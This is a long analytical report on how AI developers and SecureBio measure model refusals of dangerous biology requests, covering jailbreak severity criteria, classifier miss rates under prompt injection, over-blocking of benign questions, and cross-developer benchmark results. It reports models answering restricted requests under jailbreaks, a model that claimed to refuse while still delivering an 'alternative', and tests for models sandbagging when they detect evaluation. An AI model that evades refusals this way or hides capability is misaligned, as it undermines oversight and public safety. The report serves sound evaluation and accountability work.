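A decline is hard to interpret without its size. Anthropic reports multi-turn results for child safety and self-harm with margins of error of up to 14 points, so a small drop in biology could easily be due to chance. But Anthropic's reviewers also noticed changes that would matter for biological misuse. Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat more willing than Mythos 5 to accept an explanation that made a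 harmful request seem legitimate. Mythos 5 had been particularly good at considering what a series of harmless-looking requests added up to, and an attacker who needs many answers would benefit if its successor did this less reliably.

The September scores cannot substitute for scores from Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that model's card, lists biological threats and general harmlessness as separate chapters, so Anthropic seems to have kept the arrangement of its earlier cards.

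### How Anthropic grades jailbreaks

Anthropic rates the severity of a jailbreak by four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and abilities they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization depends on how much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

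A critical jailbreak is one that is easy to find and use, works on almost any task, and unlocks a model that greatly helps attackers. By September Anthropic had found no evidence of one for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. However, it developed this framework for cybersecurity and reports the finding in the cybersecurity chapters of its system cards. The biology chapters cover what the models can do and don't cover how well their safeguards resist attack, so Anthropic has not published the same finding for biology.

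Anthropic is also more specific about the resistance it expects in cybersecurity, saying that Fable 5's cyber classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Outsiders can at least check that standard. The UK AI Security Institute got answers to single harmful cyber questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes obtain several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get the model to complete a long task. The institute warned against using these times to compare robustness, because it had little time and was adapting its methods to a new kind of test.

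The criteria could be applied to biology, though capability gain would need some care. A jailbreak that gets past Fable's dual-use classifier gives an attacker only the difference between Fable's answer and what Opus 5 would have given anyway. The closer the two models are in biology, the less serious the jailbreak is, but also the less protection the classifier was providing.

### Over-blocking and the missing error rate

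Anthropic's best defence of the June launch is that hardly anyone lost existing access. If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5 until the classifiers improved, biologists would have kept using Opus 4.8. Under the broad block, they could still use Opus 4.8 for biology and could use Fable 5 for everything else. Anthropic also acknowledged from the start that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. The block mainly hurt developers whose programs received it instead of an answer, and they could turn on fallback or write their own.

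The case for blocking everyday questions was weaker. Anthropic added the new classifiers because it feared that the model could help expert teams with advanced research, and someone asking about a blood test is very unlikely to belong to such a team. An attacker can't get round a broad block by making research look like homework, but that protection doesn't justify blocking so many harmless questions, and Anthropic was right to narrow the block.

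Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, presented the August change as a reopening of biology, while noting that virology and toxicology remained blocked. The change mainly benefited patients, students and clinicians. Anthropic said Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, the uses in which the company sees the greatest potential benefit from AI. The value of Anthropic's approach to biologists therefore depends on how many of them its verification programme can approve, and how quickly.

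The unreported miss rate is harder to defend than the over-blocking. Each new exception for harmless questions might also let a disguised request through, so Anthropic should have reported the miss rate before and after the August revision. It has good reason to keep the missed requests secret, but an overall percentage would help an attacker very little. In 2025 it published block rates for the biological classifiers on Opus 4, and OpenAI has published the recall of its biology monitor. Anthropic's September card charts the share of harmful cybersecurity requests that each model's classifiers catch, and Fable 5.1 reaches the top of the scale. The same chart for biology, comparing the June and August classifiers, would show whether the 85% reduction weakened safety.

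## Gemini: capability levels and what the model cards report

Google DeepMind's rules for biology, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, start from what a model could do without safeguards. Refusals count in the formal decision to release a Gemini model only once the model has reached one of the levels in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Google published the first version of the framework in May 2024, and the current one, version 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026.

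### The critical level and the warnings below it

Google rates biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks together, under one critical capability level (CCL) called CBRN uplift level 1. It also has two lower thresholds. The tracked capability level (TCL), which Google introduced in version 3.1, covers less severe harm, and the alert threshold gives early warning that a model is approaching the CCL.

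| Level | When a model reaches it | What Google then does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The model may reach the CCL before Google next assesses it | Studies how close the model is, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan |
| CBRN uplift TCL | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm" | Adds safeguards in proportion to the risk, and judges the remaining risk before any outside release |
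| CBRN uplift level 1 (the CCL) | The model helps the same actors enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Does the same, and also writes a safety case and applies stronger security against theft |

Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the CCL even if a competitor's model already offers the same help. Expected harm combines the likelihood of an attack with the damage it would do, and a model could reach the CCL by increasing either. Google doesn't define "significant" or "severe" numerically, and outsiders can't tell where the boundary between them is.

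Google's definition also leaves out help for experts working on new threats. OpenAI's Critical tier and Anthropic's CB-2 cover such help, but Google has no second CBRN level for it. A model useful mainly to a well-funded team could in principle stay below both of Google's levels.

Google uses an alert threshold because it assesses models at intervals. Suppose a score of 70 on some test corresponded to the CCL, and models gained up to 10 points between assessments. An alert threshold of 65 would be too high, because a model scoring 64 could pass 70 before the next assessment. A threshold of 60 would give enough warning. Google may adjust its thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up.

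Google may also update an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. This is defensible, since an early warning that goes off too soon isn't much use. But Google decides whether the warning was premature, and it also has an interest in releasing the model.

### How refusals enter the release decision

If a model reaches neither the TCL nor the CCL, Google treats its CBRN risk as acceptable for release. The framework then requires no evidence about refusals, although Google says it applies safeguards before models reach these levels. By adding the TCL, Google lowered the capability level at which it must show that its biological safeguards work.

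For a model at either level, Google judges the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. These may include safety training, monitoring of inputs and outputs, account enforcement, user verification and bug bounties. Google gives the refusal rate together with resistance to jailbreaks as an example of evidence that attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards, but it sets no pass mark for either. At the CCL, Google must also write a safety case, an argument, which others can assess, that the severe risks are now acceptable.

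Google also considers factors that have little to do with how well Gemini refuses, such as what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer followed it, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. Google says that some safeguards achieve much less for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

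Another factor is how often people have tried to misuse comparable models. A record of few attempts could justify weaker safeguards, but it is poor evidence about a rare kind of attack and a model with new abilities.

An "appropriate governance function" inside Google makes the final decision. The framework doesn't name this body, whereas OpenAI names its Safety Advisory Group. A Substack review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the TCLs and the stricter security standard but calls the new governance section thin, which is hard to dispute because the section is a single short paragraph. The review also criticises Google for still relying on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

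Google has a separate rule for security against theft. For a model that reaches the critical capability level (CCL), it recommends protection designed to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, because it considers the people who would gain most from the model's help unlikely to be able to steal it. Google may still publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, if it decides the benefits outweigh the risks. Anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the refusal training, so a refusal score would be very weak evidence of how safe such a release is.

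### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

In 2025, Google concluded under the second version of its framework that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a CCL in any area, including CBRN, although some of its capabilities had increased significantly over earlier Gemini models. The third version, which followed in September 2025, sharpened the CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025). The earlier finding therefore does not show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would have reached a CCL under the present wording, and it also predates the TCL.

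With Gemini 3 Pro, Google began publishing its detailed assessment separately from the summary. In November 2025, it released the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and a shorter model card. According to Google DeepMind, the safety reports contain its full evaluation results and safeguard plans, and the model cards summarise them.

Not every later model got its own report. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) introduced a successor to Gemini 3 Pro in February as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks, but in July 2026 Google DeepMind's safety page still listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report. The framework permits this because it requires a full assessment before a new model's first general release, but requires another for a later version only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. Google treats two versions as the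 same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run.

The CBRN capability chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) runs to about 12 pages, twice the length of the whole first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google assesses the CCL and the TCL separately and adds further static evaluations, which are normally fixed sets of questions. The report also has sections on independent external testing and on whether the model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly, which would make a dangerous model look safe.

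Google released Argon to the public that month. Under the framework, this means Google judged the CBRN risk acceptable, but not necessarily that Argon was below the CCL, since Google can also release a model at that level if the safeguards are good enough. Readers of any Gemini card therefore need to check whether Google is claiming that the model is below the CCL or only that the framework allowed its release.

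Google followed with two more Gemini 4 models within weeks, opening Carbon to selected users by October 28 and releasing Neon on November 18. On November 23, the index of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed a card for Argon but none for Carbon or Neon.

Google may have treated Carbon as a limited release, and its framework lets it skip the full assessment for releases to small groups of trusted testers. Google may also count both models as versions of Argon. Even then, Argon's biological findings would apply to the newer models only if Google had checked, partly with general benchmarks, that they were not much more capable than Argon.

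### When the documents appeared

| Model | Public access | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | No card by April 9; a six-page card followed, then a technical report |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Card and framework report the same month |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted defenders by October 1, 2026; everyone on October 13 | Card dated October 13; full report dated October |
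| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected users by October 28, 2026 | No card listed on November 23 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18, 2026 | No card listed on November 23 |

The delay in publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card drew the sharpest criticism. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw it as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. After the card appeared, a second Fortune article quoted Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, who called the card's safety information "meager".

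Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would come once the final version was widely available. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the same policy, with one detailed report for each model family. This is a fair reason to delay fully describing a model that is still changing, but a weaker one for delaying the safety results, because people can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product.

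Google did better with Gemini 3. A comment in Mowshowitz's newsletter credits the company for publishing a model card and safety results alongside the public release. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google also promises more essential information than earlier cards contained.

Google released Argon in two stages. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on October 1 that Google was giving it first to trusted cybersecurity specialists through its Fairwind Program. On October 13, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general access for developers, companies, scientists and consumers. Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) the same day. The public therefore got Argon and its card together, at least 12 days after the first outside users got the model.

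### Safeguard results and the problem of relative scores

The full report is the best starting point for biology-specific results on Argon's safeguards. One section examines how well the safeguards cover CBRN, and another examines how well they resist attacks involving chemical and biological harm. Together these sections take up about two pages, far less space than Google gives to the model's capabilities. The report also covers training, safeguards that act while the model is running, and enforcement against accounts. Google had already added blocks outside the model for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and SecureBio detected these as a rise in refusals.

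Google's broader safety claims can be harder to interpret. It described the Gemini 2.5 models as substantially better than earlier models at giving safe responses without obstructing useful requests or lecturing people. Because this comparison is relative and covers all subjects, it doesn't show how often the models give dangerous biological help.

Even if the improvement were given as a number, readers would still need the starting rate to interpret it. The next table works through two invented starting rates that would both fit a developer's report that violations fell by 50%.

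| | Start at 10% | Start at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate afterwards | 5% | 0.1% |
| Unsafe answers still given per 10,000 harmful requests | 500 | 10 |
| Chance of withstanding 100 independent attempts, before and after | 0.003%, then 0.6% | 82%, then 90% |
| Responses needed per model to distinguish the fall from chance | About 200 | About 11,500 |

The first model is still easy to misuse after its improvement. The second was already fairly robust before its improvement, and its developer would need a very large test to show that anything had changed, because a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% on 1,000 prompts is a difference of one response.

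Reporting the change in percentage points would be slightly more informative. If violations fell by 5 points, the earlier rate must have been at least 5%. "5% lower" could mean a drop of either 5 points or a twentieth of the old rate. For a model that started at 10%, the new rate would be 5% on the first reading and 9.5% on the second.

Relative scores are most misleading when violations and over-refusals move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests, and reports that violations halved and over-refusals doubled. If violations fell from 10% to 5% and over-refusals rose from 1% to 2%, the developer prevented 50 unsafe answers and refused 10 more legitimate requests. If violations fell from 0.2% to 0.1% and over-refusals rose from 10% to 20%, it prevented one unsafe answer and refused 100 more legitimate requests. The relative scores are identical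 in both cases, so a biologist could not use them to tell which had happened.

If Google gave the absolute violation rate for one Gemini model, readers could calculate the rates for the others from the relative changes, provided that the prompts and the grader stayed the same.

The framework does not require Google to publish such a rate. Its disclosure rules cover models that have reached a CCL and pose a serious risk that Google has not mitigated. In that case, Google aims to inform the authorities, though it may withhold proprietary or sensitive details, and it "may also consider" telling other organisations. In a filing published by the OECD, Google says it may use outside evaluators if it needs another signal of how close a model is to a CCL.

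In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google cites "safety and security reasons" for not naming its sources of new human-written training data. Such reasons are much weaker grounds for withholding an overall percentage for biology, as they are for Anthropic's unpublished miss rate.

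## Grok: violation rates and a numerical limit

Unlike Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI, which makes the Grok models and now also trades as SpaceXAI, has published a pass mark for how reliably its models must refuse dangerous biology requests. From August 2025 to June 2026, its safety rules allowed it to release a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. However, the main refusal scores in xAI's cards come from a different and much broader test, so it is hard to tell whether Grok ever met the limit.

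### The general refusal test

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported at the time. The card it later published is dated August 20. To test refusals, xAI assembled thousands of requests that showed clear intent to commit serious crimes, translated them into several languages, and had another model judge whether Grok refused. It then repeated the test with a jailbreak in either the user's message or the system prompt. The score is the violation rate, which some of the cards call an answer rate.

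xAI also runs AgentHarm, an outside benchmark that asks a model with tools to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The results below come from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Plain requests | User jailbreak | System jailbreak | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
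| Grok 4, API | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Grok 4, web | 0.00 | 0.01 | Not tested | Not reported |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | Not reported |

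While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that it had scored earlier models only on the English prompts. Grok 4.1's higher rates, 5% and 7%, are xAI's first truly multilingual results, so they can't be compared directly with the zeros above them and don't show that Grok had become less safe.

Grok 4.1 also answered fewer requests when xAI added a jailbreak, which looks odd. xAI says this test measures whether an attack makes the model answer requests it would otherwise have refused, so the jailbreak columns may count only the extra answers. In that case, the reasoning version could have answered about 9% of requests under attack, not 2%. The jailbreaks may instead have made the bad intent more obvious.

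Grok 4.20 carried out 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, about twice Grok 4's rate, although it answered almost none of the harmful requests in chat. AgentHarm is not a biology test, but the gap between Grok 4.20's AgentHarm and chat results suggests that a low violation rate in chat is poor evidence of how a model behaves with tools.

Little of the chat test concerns biology either. xAI lists 12 prohibited categories for it, and biological weapons share one of them with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

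### What a score of 0.00 can mean

The formula for withstanding repeated attacks also applies to a set of independent test prompts. A model with a true violation rate of 3% would produce no violations on 100 such prompts about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). At the usual 95% confidence level, a result of zero violations rules out only rates above about 3% with 100 prompts, or above about 0.3% with 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives the approximate limit.

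xAI's zeros may not even be clean results, because it rounds to two decimal places. On a set of 3,000 prompts (xAI gives the size only as "several thousand"), 14 violations would be a rate of 0.47%, which rounds to 0.00. If each of the 12 categories had 250 prompts and all 14 violations concerned CBRN weapons, Grok would have answered 5.6% of the requests in that category. This is an extreme case, but the published score doesn't exclude it.

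Suppose instead that Grok refused all 250 CBRN prompts, and that a quarter of them concerned biology. Refusals on all of those roughly 62 prompts would still be consistent with a true violation rate of nearly 5% for biology. The uncertainty would be greater still because some prompts are translations of one another, and a model that refuses a question in English will probably refuse it in Spanish too.

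A zero also applies only to the kind of prompt in the test. Grok 4.20 scored 0.00 for system jailbreaks in the refusal test, but xAI also ran an automated audit in which another system built detailed scenarios to pressure the model into helping with misuse. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 14% of the chat scenarios and in 32% of the agentic scenarios with an altered system prompt. xAI acknowledged that the model had become more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse.

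### Filters for restricted biology and chemistry

xAI's input filters are more relevant to biology than its general refusal test. In its Risk Management Framework, xAI (2025) identified five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon: planning, getting around supply controls, obtaining dangerous materials, understanding or altering a pathogen's harmful traits, and laboratory methods for pathogens that infect animals. SecureBio was among the outside organisations that helped choose them. Filters look for these topics in conversations, and when one fires, the user gets a short message declining to answer.

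The filters block requests by topic, whereas xAI trains Grok itself to refuse requests that show clear intent to break the law. Grok would probably answer a dual-use question that shows no such intent, but the filters might block it, so they matter more against disguised requests.

For Grok 4.1, xAI reported how many restricted requests the filter missed:

| Restricted subject | Missed, direct requests | Missed, with prompt injection |
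|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3% | 20% |
| Chemistry | 0% | 12% |

The filter missed one in five biology requests under attack, nearly seven times its miss rate without an attack. Less than five months later, xAI wrote only that the filter refuses "almost all direct requests" in the Grok 4.20 card, and gave no miss rate with or without an attack.

### Did Grok meet the limit?

xAI made it a condition of deployment to maintain "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The queries came from an internal benchmark of benign and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which xAI developed with SecureBio. The limit covers only the restricted ones, so over-refusal doesn't count against a system.

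The newsletter post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that xAI didn't specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. The distinction matters for Grok 4.1, because the filter's miss rate for biology was below 5% on direct requests but four times the limit under attack.

Grok may still refuse a request that gets past the filter. To keep the whole system's violation rate below 5% under attack, it would have had to refuse more than three-quarters of the biology requests that the filter missed. It might well refuse that many if they were openly malicious, but it would probably answer many that looked like ordinary research.

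It's unclear whether even the 3% miss rate on direct requests meets the limit, because xAI doesn't give the number of prompts in the filter test or say whether they came from the benchmark to which the limit applied. Three misses in 100 prompts would be consistent with a true rate as high as 7.6%, while 30 misses in 1,000 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%.

In December 2025 xAI (2025) renamed its rules the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and kept the limit word for word. The version that took effect on June 30, 2026 has no such number. xAI (2026) now requires each risk to meet acceptance criteria that include "a margin of security", and judges all the evidence together, including expert red-teaming. It doesn't publish the criteria in numerical form.

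### What changed with Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) gives separate refusal results for biology. The table below converts all its scores to the share of requests the model failed to refuse.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Dangerous biology requests | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Dangerous chemistry requests | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Most severe dual-use biology requests | 16.7% | 9.3% |
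| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long-horizon jailbreaks | Not reported | 1.0% |

SpaceXAI does not say how many prompts it used, but if every prompt counts equally, Grok 4.5's failure rate of 2.1% in biology requires at least 47 prompts, and its 3.3% in chemistry requires at least 30. If the sets were that small, Grok 4.6's perfect scores would be consistent with true failure rates as high as about 6% in biology and 9.5% in chemistry, and it would have failed only one fewer prompt than Grok 4.5 in each subject.

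The biology set also contains benign questions, but SpaceXAI doesn't report what share of them Grok refused. It does report that share for cybersecurity, where it was 0.0%.

The dual-use result may be closer to what the old limit was meant to cover. SpaceXAI describes these requests as non-malicious but potentially useful for dangerous biological work, a description that would also fit much of the laboratory research on xAI's 2025 list of restricted topics. An answer rate of 9.3% would be nearly twice the old limit. But SpaceXAI appears to have run this test without its production safeguards, so the complete product may answer fewer of these requests.

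The new card has no AgentHarm score and no miss rates for the filters. The filters may also cover fewer products. In 2025 xAI had biology filters on all its products, but SpaceXAI now mentions them only on "some deployment surfaces".

Grok 4.6 did much worse on an outside test of disguised requests run by the bioinformatics company LatchBio. According to SpaceXAI, it refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and was the only model tested to exceed 50% on both. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* attributes this behaviour mainly to the model itself rather than to input classifiers.

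These figures may not apply to Grok 4.7, which SpaceXAI released in September with what it called "an entirely new safeguard stack". The announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), reports only one biological safety score, 62.4% on LatchBio's benchmark. That score combines refusals of dangerous tasks with completion of routine ones, so it can't be converted into a violation rate.

### Is a numerical limit worth having?

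Outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a numerical limit, but not whether it has kept to an unspecified margin of security. If xAI had reported an answer rate of 6% on its restricted queries, anyone could have seen that, under its own rule, it should not release the system.

The objection to the limit is that a developer who also chooses the questions can make it easy to meet. Suppose a system answers 1% of blunt requests and 20% of disguised ones. On a test with 800 blunt and 200 disguised requests, it would answer 48 of the 1,000 and pass with a rate of 4.8%. With 500 of each, the same system would answer 105 and fail with a rate of 10.5%, more than twice the limit.

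xAI's results give some support to this objection. Grok 4.6 improved on the company's own jailbreak set but got worse on StrongREJECT, which outsiders designed. Grok 4 scored between 0.00 and 0.01 on xAI's refusal tests, yet Microsoft's *Grok 4* catalogue page records lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks than those of other models Microsoft evaluated and offered directly. Microsoft's tests cover harmful content in general, so they don't show that Grok 4 was weak in biology.

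The limit was also fairly lax. At a rate of 5%, someone who made 14 independent attempts would be more likely than not to get at least one answer. Heidecke of OpenAI had already called 99% insufficient, and xAI required only a little over 95%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless" because meeting them is little evidence of safety.

That judgement of the biology limit is a little harsh. SecureBio helped develop the benchmark, which made it less likely that xAI had simply picked easy questions, though xAI still controlled the test. The company could have fixed the main weaknesses by stating the number of prompts, applying the limit when the model was under attack, and letting SecureBio keep the questions and run the test. It instead removed the number, which made its release decisions harder to check.

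SpaceXAI states in the Grok 4.6 card that the model is below its framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, but the June framework doesn't give a figure for any of them. The model scored 67.4% on SecureBio's virology test, about three times the human experts' average, so any threshold for that test must be above 67.4%.

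## Independent tests by SecureBio

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each choose the questions for their own refusal tests, so readers can't use the scores to compare models from different companies. SecureBio gives models from all four companies the same questions in its refusal benchmark, BioTIER. It has found very large differences between developers, and sometimes between May and July results for the same model. SecureBio also tests some of OpenAI's models before release with part of their safeguards switched off. In October 2026, this testing found a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra that a test of the finished product would have missed.

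### How BioTIER works

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological questions into three tiers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts by hand, and the benchmark includes only prompts that their reviewers agreed on.

| Tier | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the highest-risk topics | No ordinary user or scientist, only specially vetted safety testers |
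| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Research with legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions close to risky subjects | Everyone |

Each model gets a refuse score, which is the share of the 398 prompts in the first two tiers that it declines, and a permit score, which is the share of the 144 prompts in the third tier that it answers. Sixty of those 144 are borderline questions, such as high-level ones about virology or biosafety rules. The other 84 cover everyday subjects like enzymes and stem cells.

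Models often refuse only part of a request, so SecureBio needed a rule for what counts as a refusal. If the developer's system reports that a filter blocked the request, SecureBio records a refusal. Otherwise, a jury of three small models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, judges the response by majority vote. A response that contains the specific content the user asked for counts as an answer, even if it is incomplete or full of warnings, while one that gives only general background counts as a refusal. The jury was unanimous on about 96% of the responses it judged. SecureBio runs every prompt ten times and averages the results.

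A simpler grader that looked for phrases like "I can't help with that" would make serious mistakes. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model stated a refusal in every run of one protein-design task. It still earned marks because it then proposed an "alternative" that met many of the original task's criteria. BioTIER's jury would probably have counted those responses as answers.

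The jury doesn't assess whether an answer is correct or how dangerous it is, so the refuse score shows how willing a model is to discuss restricted subjects. That willingness limits how much dangerous information the model could give, but the score doesn't measure how much the model would help an attacker. BioTIER also uses only single messages in English, without jailbreaks.

### Results across developers

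SecureBio ran BioTIER on 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. The table shows some of these models. Where it gives a range for the permit score, SecureBio reported that range for a group that included the model.

| Model | Refuse score | Permit score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% in May, 68.0% in July | 95–98% in May |
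| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 98–100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% in May, 52.3% in July | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% in May, 73.5% in July | 98–100% |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | 98–100% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 33.4% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | 98–100% |

Eight Claude models scored above 90% on the refuse set, and no other developer's model did. Anthropic's smaller and older models were much more permissive, with Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring 41.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 scoring 28.1%. These scores are low mostly because Anthropic reserves its ASL-3 protections for its more capable models.

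The strictest models also refused the largest number of benign prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about 34 of the 144. These refusals were concentrated among the 60 prompts on borderline subjects. If all of them were in that group, the model refused more than half of it.

A developer can raise a model's refuse score with little effect on its permit score. Google's API-level blocks raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refuse score by 28 points and changed its permit score by no more than about two. All of the refusals came from the model itself before Google added the blocks, but nearly all were API-level blocks afterwards.

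One theme in the highest-risk tier accounted for more than 40% of the prompts that each of the four strictest models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. SecureBio left the theme's name out of the paper for safety. A developer whose own test set omitted that theme could see its model score close to 100% and never find the weakness.

The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all fell in the lower half of the range. OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most among them, but still less than half of the prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and consulting five more models would have raised the total only to 388. An attacker whom Claude refuses can therefore ask another model, so Claude's strictness protects the public only to the extent that Claude could provide information that those models can't. SecureBio estimates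 that closed models are around four months ahead of open ones.

This is a strong argument against relying on any one company's refusals. But BioTIER can't show how much the permissive models matter in practice, because a model that answers 95% of the dangerous questions may get many of them wrong.

Developers can also apply to run BioTIER themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the Beam model a refuse score of 64.6%, the second-highest of the 13 models it compares. That rank depends heavily on which models were included. Eight Claude models scored above 90% in SecureBio's own runs, so the 13 presumably included at most one of them.

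### Why GPT-6 Astra scored 82.9% and not 99.8%

SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra on BioTIER with its safeguards on, and OpenAI printed the results in the model's system card.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Designated requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests answered | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra wrongly answered about 68 of the 398 restricted prompts, compared with about 135 for Sol. It wrongly declined about 7 of the 144 benign ones, compared with 1 or 2 for Sol.

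In OpenAI's own evaluation, Astra scored 0.998 on severe prompts without its monitors. SecureBio's figure is 17 points lower, even though its test included safeguards that should have raised the score, because SecureBio used different prompts, a different policy boundary and a different grader.

The mix of prompts explains very little of the gap. More than a third of BioTIER's restricted prompts are dual-use, and Astra scored slightly lower on OpenAI's dual-use prompts, at 0.970. But if Astra had matched its two OpenAI scores on SecureBio's two tiers, its refuse score would still have been 98.8%. BioTIER's individual prompts may also be harder than OpenAI's, or less like the ones Astra trained on.

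The policy boundary probably matters more. OpenAI lets ordinary users get general explanations of dual-use subjects, whereas SecureBio wants models to refuse all second-tier questions unless the user is a verified scientist. For example, if a user asked how a laboratory technique works in principle, OpenAI's policy would allow a textbook explanation. If SecureBio had placed that question in its second tier, the jury would record a failure because the answer contained the substance of what the user asked for.

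OpenAI doesn't break the 82.9% down by tier, which makes it hard to tell how worrying the failures are. If all 68 were dual-use prompts, Astra answered 46% of that tier, perhaps largely as OpenAI intended. If all were in the highest-risk tier, it answered 27% of that tier. The failures were presumably a mix.

The grading criteria also differ. OpenAI's grader checks whether a response breaks the company's policy, while SecureBio's jury checks whether the user got what they asked for. OpenAI notes that SecureBio found considerable variation in risk among the GPT-5.6 Sol responses counted as answers. Some of Astra's 68 failures may therefore have been harmless. However, OpenAI wrote the policy behind the 0.998, so that score measures how well Astra follows OpenAI's rules, not whether the rules are strict enough.

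### Scores that change after release

While preparing the BioTIER paper, SecureBio found that refusal scores can change quickly. On July 2, 2026, it repeated its May test on four leading models with the same prompts and graders. Only Claude Opus 4.8's score was unchanged, at about 95%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had become much stricter, while GPT-5.5's score had fallen by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12.

SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly and publishes the results. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers October 6 to early November. Most models' scores stayed flat, but two changed substantially:

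| Model | Score | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Permit | 37.3% (October 29) | 56.7% (November 5) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refuse | About 99% | About 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | Refuse | 88.5% (early October) | About 80% (early November) |
| Grok 4.7 | Permit | About 97% | Slightly higher |

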